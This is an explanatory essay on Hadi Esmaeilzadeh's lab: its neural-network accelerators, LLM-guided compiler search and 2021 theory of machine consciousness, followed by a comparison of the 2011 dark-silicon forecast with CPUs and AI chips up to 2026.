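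Unlike the 2012 NPU, Bit Fusion does not reduce accuracy, because other researchers had already trained the low-precision networks to match the accuracy of 32-bit ones. But two of the eight networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, needed layers twice as wide to make up for the lower precision, which meant about four times as many multiplications. Their speedup over Eyeriss was only 1.9×, compared with 13× for a network that used 1-bit numbers almost throughout.

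Sharma and colleagues also estimated that a 16 nm version would be only 16% slower than Nvidia's 250-watt Titan Xp GPU while drawing 0.9 watts. This is the least reliable of the comparisons because it sets the calculated power of an unbuilt chip against the maximum power rating of a product on sale, and because the GPU could not calculate with numbers shorter than 8 bits.

### Everything except matrix multiplication

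Bit Fusion speeds up multiply-and-add operations, which make up more than 99% of the arithmetic in the networks the team tested and mostly belong to matrix multiplications. In *Tandem Processor* (2024), Ghodrati, Kinzer and colleagues from the lab conceded that researchers, "including ourselves", had concentrated too much on matrix multiplications and neglected other operations, such as rearranging data or turning a list of scores into probabilities. VGG-16, an image network from 2014, used three types of these other operations, while language models such as GPT-2 use ten.

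These operations involve little arithmetic but can be slow because most of them spend their time waiting for memory. On one conventional design, they took up 81% of the running time of EfficientNet, an image network. Ghodrati and colleagues describe the bottleneck in terms of Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would make that network at most about 1.2 times as fast (1/0.81).

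Their solution is a small programmable processor that sits beside the matrix unit and works on each block of results as it arrives. It can do only simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. Programmers build more complicated functions from that arithmetic, so a new type of operation does not require a new circuit. To save time, the processor has special circuits for stepping through data in regular patterns, and it has none of the registers in which an ordinary processor holds its operands.

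Across seven networks, the Tandem Processor was 2.7 times as fast as a design with a fixed circuit for each common operation and used 20.6 times less energy. However, the fixed-circuit design sometimes had to send work to a processor outside the chip, which is slow and wastes energy. A fairer comparison is with a design similar to Google's TPU, which has a general-purpose vector unit on the chip. The Tandem Processor was 2.6 times as fast as that design and used 1.4 times less energy. The newest networks in the test were BERT and GPT-2, both several years old by 2024.

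The lab has since worked on software for large language models. A compiler can rewrite a program in many ways that leave its results unchanged, for instance by splitting a loop into blocks that fit in fast memory. The best choice at each step depends on the earlier ones, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. Tang, Priebe and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING COMPILER*, have a language model suggest the next change. The program keeps a tree of versions and extends the one with the highest value of

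W/N + c√(ln Nₚ / N)

where W is the total reward a version has earned, N is how often the search has visited it, Nₚ is the same count for its parent, and c is a constant. The first term favours versions that have done well and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. The language model sees the code of the chosen version and its two predecessors, with the changes made so far and their predicted speeds.

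This method sped up layers from five AI models by an average of 5.0× across five general-purpose processors, with about a sixth as many trial versions as TVM, an established compiler for neural networks. It sped up the whole of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, by 4.0× with about a quarter as many trial versions as TVM. Bad suggestions from the language model that proposes changes waste time but can't make the results wrong, because the compiler accepts only changes from a list of valid ones.

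In another 2025 paper, which *MemLLM* (2026) cites, the lab proposed using hardware inside the storage device to speed up retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers.

### "Conscious AI"

Esmaeilzadeh's interests also include the philosophy and psychology of consciousness, according to the biography on the *people* page of GeneSys, the lab's open-source chip project. *Conscious AI* (Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi, 2021) sets out a theory of how machines might become conscious and how an observer could tell. Esmaeilzadeh and Reza Vaezi, of Kennesaw State University, contributed equally to the paper, tossed a coin to decide the order of their names, and revised the paper in May 2022.

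Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi begin by claiming that AI systems of the time were essentially very efficient at classifying and at predicting numbers, neither of which requires consciousness. They then adopt a scale from Huang and Rust, two researchers on service work, that has four levels of intelligence: mechanical, analytical, intuitive and empathic. AI had mastered much of the first two. Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi argue that the other two depend on creativity and empathy, which in humans are tied to consciousness, so AI will need something similar to consciousness to reach them. They think a machine could have it without any biology. They do not try to explain what consciousness is or propose a program that would produce it.

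Their theory builds on the work of the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who thought consciousness arises between individuals rather than inside one. In his account, animals exchange gestures, and a gesture becomes a symbol once it means the same thing to both sides. Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi add that the machines must create the language themselves. They require at least two AI agents in a shared environment, each with an internal state. The agents must exchange new signals, agree on what they mean, and use them to communicate their internal states to each other.

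They expect three stages. First the agents agree on a signal for a fixed object, which works like a noun. Next the agents find a way to describe something that changes, such as a decaying apple. Finally they describe how their own handling of symbols is changing. An observer who sees the agents agree about at least one such internal state may conclude that they are conscious. Humans might not understand the agents' language, so the observer would have to look for indirect signs, such as two machines cooperating on a task nobody programmed them to do.

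This is why they reject human-like language as the goal of AI research. A machine passes the Turing test if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi object that the test could only identify a thinking machine once it was fully developed, and that a machine could be conscious without ever talking like a person. They apply their own standard to two Facebook chatbots that, according to news reports in 2017, had invented a language. The chatbots did not meet it because they had only rearranged English words from their training.

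Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi criticise earlier theories because an outsider can't confirm that something has an inner life unless it reports one, but their own detection rule also relies on reports, from one machine to another. This is a serious weakness, because a report can be accurate without any experience behind it. A program could tell another how its memory is changing, in a code the two had developed, and we still wouldn't know whether either feels anything. They also write that "If there is no other, there is no consciousness". Taken literally, this would mean a creature that had never met another could not feel pain, which is hard to believe.

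The claim about intuition and empathy is easier to test. In 2021 Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi noted that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, could not yet hold a live conversation. By 2026 language models could converse on almost any subject, write fiction and give emotional advice, all of which the paper places beyond classification. They learned human language first, although Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi had said that a conscious machine must create its own language before learning ours. Today's models can also work together. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes several models improving the same program through a shared search tree, but the researchers designed that arrangement for them.

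So the systems do much of the work that was supposed to need something like consciousness, without passing the paper's test for it. Either the work does not need consciousness or the test fails to detect it. Esmaeilzadeh and Vaezi could reply that a language model only imitates empathy. That may be true, but their prediction was about service jobs, and an imitation that satisfies the customer is enough for those. The models' abilities do not settle whether they are conscious, but they are evidence against the claim that AI had to become conscious, or nearly so, before it could do this work.

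The paper also contains Esmaeilzadeh's most direct statements about AI and society. He and Vaezi ask whether people would have the right to unplug or delete a conscious machine, and whether machines that serve humans would need labour rights. They call for laws establishing who is responsible for what an AI does, and suggest that a universal basic income might be necessary if empathic AI replaces millions of service workers. Their only remark on controlling advanced AI, based on Huang and Rust, is that humans may not fully control how empathic AI evolves. The *BibTeX records* of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, list several papers by Esmaeilzadeh on privacy between 2020 and April 2024, but none whose title mentions AI risk, alignment or governance.

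## How the forecast compares with processors and AI chips up to December 2026

By 2026 manufacturers had gone well past 8 nm, at least in the names they give their process nodes, so it is possible to check most of the 2011 forecast. General-purpose processors fell short of the old trend by roughly as much as Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues expected, though designers mostly slowed the cores down instead of switching them off. Moore's law lasted about a decade longer than they warned it might, and AI chips improved far more than they thought GPU-like designs could. In 2023 the five authors wrote an invited retrospective on the paper for a collection covering 25 years of ISCA, the conference where they had presented it. (Microsoft's listing of the piece misdates the original to 2014.)

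### Clock speed

A Nehalem core of 2008 ran at 3.2 GHz. At 8 nm, it would reach about 12.3 GHz under the ITRS projections and 4.3 GHz under the conservative ones, which assume frequency rises about 6% per node. In 2023, Intel's Core i9-13900KS could reach 6 GHz. Roach (2026) reported in *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4* that Intel's next desktop processors, Nova Lake, were still unreleased on 1 December 2026. Haslam (2026) reported in *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* that a leak gives them a top speed of 5.5 GHz.

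These are peak speeds, which the fastest cores reach when the chip has power to spare. Even so, they are only about half the ITRS figure, and the conservative forecast was much closer. The optimistic 7.9× speedup assumed the ITRS clock speeds, so real chips could reach it only by other means, such as doing more work in each clock cycle.

### Speed at a fixed power and area

The table below shows how much of the gain in server processor performance since 2008 came from higher power. The Xeon figures come from a lecture by the computer architect Hennessy (2019), *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, and the EPYC figures are AMD's own ratings. The last column multiplies cores by base clock speed, divides by watts, and compares the result with the 2008 chip.

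| Processor | Node | Cores | Base clock | Rated power | Cores × clock per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core i7-965 (Nehalem, 2008) | 45 nm | 4 | 3.2 GHz | 130 W | 1× |
| Xeon E7-8890 (2016) | 14 nm | 24 | 2.2 GHz | 165 W | 3.3× |
| EPYC 7742 (2019) | 7 nm | 64 | 2.25 GHz | 225 W | 6.5× |
| EPYC 9965 (2024) | 3 nm | 192 | 2.25 GHz | 500 W | 8.8× |

Multiplying a chip's core count by its clock speed gives a crude measure of what it can do on perfectly parallel work. By that measure, the 2024 chip has 34 times the capacity of the 2008 one, above the 2011 paper's target of 32×, but it also uses 3.8 times the power. At equal power, the gain is 8.8×. The measure leaves out that newer cores do more in each clock cycle. If they do twice as much, the gain at equal power is about 18×, which is between the 11.3× and 59× that the team's simpler calculation gave for highly parallel software under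 the two transistor forecasts.

Designers also used more silicon, whereas the 2011 model held the area constant. The EPYC 7742 consists of nine pieces with a total area of about 1,000 mm², compared with 263 mm² for the Nehalem chip.

Desktop chips are a better test for ordinary programs because their power has changed less. Nasir (2026), in *Intel reportedly adding two new 22-core SKUs with game-boosting cache*, reported a rumour of a 22-core Nova Lake chip rated at 125 watts, the same as the 2011 model's power budget for the cores. The match is loose because Intel lets such chips exceed their rating for a time. The chip would have 5.5 times as many cores as the Nehalem. For it to be 32 times as fast, even on perfectly parallel work, each core would have to be 5.8 times as fast as a Nehalem core, and the higher clock speed would contribute a factor of at most 1.7.

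Under Amdahl's law, a program that is 95% parallel runs 3.1× faster on 22 cores than on 4 cores of the same speed. If the 22 cores are also twice as fast, the total speedup is 6.2×. This illustrative figure falls between the forecasts of 3.7× and 7.9×, and it's hard to choose plausible numbers that would get an ordinary program anywhere near 32×.

### How much of the chip is dark

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues expected dark silicon to dominate CPU-like chips by 2021 and GPU-like chips by 2015 under the ITRS scaling figures, or by 2016 and 2012 under conservative ones. Chipmakers do not publish the dark fraction of their products, so the evidence on this forecast is indirect.

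In his lecture, Hennessy said that one core of the 24-core Xeon could run at 3.4 GHz, but with all of them running the clock had to drop to 2.2 GHz to stay within 165 watts. If power rose in proportion to clock speed, running them all at 3.4 GHz would have taken 255 watts. The real figure would probably be higher, since faster clocks usually need a higher voltage. Hennessy then estimated that a 64-core chip at 7 nm would need 250 watts to run every core at 4 GHz, and that a limit of 180 watts would leave only 46 cores active and 28% of the 64 dark.

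AMD released a 64-core chip at 7 nm later that year. It can run all 64 cores within 225 watts, at a base speed of 2.25 GHz. AMD kept every core on and slowed them all down, as Bin Sohail and colleagues had recommended in 2011.

The power shortage itself was real. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) built a model of chip performance from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. They estimate that an 800-watt limit reduces the throughput of a large 5 nm chip (800 mm²) by about 70% compared with unlimited power. Losing that much throughput doesn't mean that half of the chip's area is off.

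The answer also depends on what counts as dark. Taylor used the word for any silicon that runs below full speed or sits idle part of the time. By that definition, a large cache is dark when a program needs little data, and a built-in graphics processor is dark while the computer compiles code. Neither is evidence of a power shortage, because both would be idle even with unlimited power.

Designers have since tried all four of the responses to dark silicon that Taylor described in 2012 as the "four horsemen":

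- Shrinking the chip. Taylor thought this would happen mainly to cheap products in competitive markets. The most powerful server and AI chips went the other way and grew.
- Dimming it. Designers can run many cores slowly, as in the EPYC chips, or run a few of them fast in short bursts. Taylor's example of bursts was a phone processor core, ARM's A15, that used far more power than a phone could sustain and could run for ten seconds at most. Both methods are now standard.
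- Specialising. Taylor's group generated small circuits for frequently used pieces of code, which cut the energy per instruction from 91 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 8. The industry built larger specialised units instead, for graphics, video and neural networks.
- A "deus ex machina", meaning a new kind of transistor that removes the problem. Taylor expected new transistor shapes to bring one-time gains, because in any transistor of the standard type it takes at least 60 millivolts to change the leakage current tenfold. Manufacturers have since changed the shape twice, but that limit still applies.

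Specialised circuits are the clearest example of literal dark silicon, since a processor usually switches them off when it has no work for them. But designers add them because they save energy, so the area they take up is not wasted.

### Moore's law after 2016

The 2011 warning about the end of Moore's law gave the wrong date, 2014–2016. Manufacturers have since introduced 10, 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes, followed by TSMC's 2 nm and Intel's 18A.

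The economic pressure behind the forecast did appear. Hennessy noted in 2019 that transistor cost was improving even more slowly than transistor density because factories had become so expensive. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, which had made AMD's processors, stopped developing its 7 nm process for financial reasons. That left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel competing at the leading edge outside China.

Each new node also improves chips less than it used to. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes deep learning chips at best 2.9 times as good, compared with the 8 times conventionally expected. On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. According to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the newest nodes from TSMC and Intel increase its density by less than 20% after a long gap, although logic circuits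 are still getting smaller.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had assumed that sales of general-purpose processors would have to fund new manufacturing nodes. Buyers of phones and AI chips paid for them instead, which kept the cycle of sales and investment going even though general-purpose processors were improving more slowly.

### Why AI chips did so much better

Even the optimistic forecast gave GPU-like chips an average speedup of only 2.7× at 8 nm. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), showed that the peak speed of the company's chips at running neural networks rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second with the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100, an increase of about 1,000 times. Dally divided the gain as follows:

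| Source of the gain | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16× |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5× |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5× |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2× |

The forecast and this result are for different kinds of programs. The 2.7× is an average over the PARSEC programs, many of which don't have enough parallel work to use a whole GPU. Neural network computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which splits into thousands of independent pieces, as ray tracing does.

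Using numbers with fewer bits saves a lot of energy. By Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. Reading 32 bits from main memory takes 640 picojoules, far more than any arithmetic on them, so shorter numbers also save energy by reducing the number of bits read.

The larger instructions reduce the overhead of fetching and decoding instructions and collecting their operands. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add needs only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the useful work. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of 8-bit numbers needs 160 picojoules, and the overhead falls to 16% of the total. Google's first TPU, a chip built only to run neural networks, took the idea further. It had 65,536 small multipliers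 and used each number it fetched up to 256 times. According to Hennessy's breakdown, control circuits take up 2% of its area, compared with 30% of an Intel Skylake core.

Dally's total counts an 8-bit operation in 2023 as equal to a 32-bit one in 2012, and its last factor applies only to networks in which two of every four weights are zero. Without those two factors, the gain is about 31×. The H100's power rating is 700 watts, three times the K20X's 235, so the gain per watt is about 10×. The 2.5× for manufacturing also understates what Moore's law contributed, because the H100 has about 80 billion transistors and the K20X about 7 billion, and the circuits for the larger instructions use many of the extra ones.

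The other way to get past the forecast's limits was to use more power. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues noticed that GPU power was already rising slightly, but kept 125 watts in their model. Nvidia's later B200 is rated at up to 1,000 watts. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, a 2025 survey by Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, covers AI hardware that uses anywhere from less than a watt to several kilowatts. The rest of the machine needs power too, and a server with eight H100s draws up to 11.3 kilowatts, twice what the GPUs use by themselves.

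AI companies could make that choice because data centre operators can afford cooling that would be too expensive for a desktop computer. The limit then moves from the chip to the building and the electricity grid. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. AI accounts for only part of each figure.

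### Approximate computing, analog circuits and living tissue

Low-precision arithmetic is approximate computing in the broad sense, since engineers accept rounding errors in return for speed and energy savings, as Esmaeilzadeh's group did with Bit Fusion. Dally gives a worst-case rounding error of 33% for a 4-bit integer format and 9% for a 4-bit format that stores logarithms. Nvidia's researchers reduce the error by giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that a few large values don't make all the small ones round to zero. Their 5 nm test chip used this method with 4-bit numbers and lost almost no accuracy on BERT, a language model. Reuther and colleagues list support for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers among the features of recent AMD and Nvidia GPUs.

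The general idea Esmaeilzadeh promoted in the MIRI interview has succeeded on a very large scale in neural networks, which developers can retrain at low precision until test scores recover. The 2012 neural processing unit, which was meant for ordinary programs, has not had the same success.

Analog computing remains a niche. Five of the more than 100 products in the Lincoln survey are analog, and they come from three companies (AIStorm, Aspinity and Mythic). None uses nervous tissue, which Esmaeilzadeh had hoped would one day be used in general-purpose computers. In 2025, the Australian company Cortical Labs launched a device with living human neurons on a chip, but it is a tool for laboratory research.

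### Whether specialisation runs out too

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued that specialised chips would reach a limit of their own. Their measure, the chip specialisation return, divides a chip's total gain by the gain from better and more numerous transistors alone. Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times as fast per unit of area in less than four years, but transistors account for a factor of 307, so better design contributed only a factor of 1.7. Graphics chips did no better, with Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal design scoring about the same as its 65 nm Tesla.

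Neural networks on FPGAs were the exception, with a return of up to 6×. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the return to level off. Assuming that 5 nm would be the last node, they projected that these chips would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast as they already were. A post on the blog Computer Architecture Today adds that parallelism can't sustain progress indefinitely, because more parallel units need more transistors and will be limited by dark silicon just as general-purpose chips are.

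The assumption about 5 nm was wrong, and the projection was for FPGAs, so Nvidia's results don't test it directly. But Dally's figures suggest that the largest gains will be hard to repeat. Instruction overhead is down to 16%, so removing it completely would improve energy efficiency by a factor of at most 1.16. Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 and can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit.

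The move from the H100 to the B200 is consistent with this. By Nvidia's ratings, peak 8-bit operations per watt rose by about 1.6×, and switching to 4-bit numbers doubled the B200's figure. Halving the number of bits, which Nvidia can do only a couple more times, contributed more than all the other changes combined.

Evidence also suggests that designers have more room for improvement than this. *Defying Moore* argues that a specialised 12 nm design could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, made at 7 and 5 nm, on deep learning tasks. If so, GPUs still use their transistors far less effectively than they could. Nvidia's 5 nm test chip reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about 17 times the H100's peak rating. But it reached that figure at its lowest voltage, where it runs very slowly, and it is only a 0.15 mm² block without the memory and connections of a full GPU.

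Memory may be the harder problem. It took up 44% of the first TPU, and new nodes barely shrink it. Reuther and colleagues note that generative AI models do less arithmetic for each number they fetch than earlier networks did, so they need more memory bandwidth. On such models, faster multipliers would spend much of their time waiting for data.
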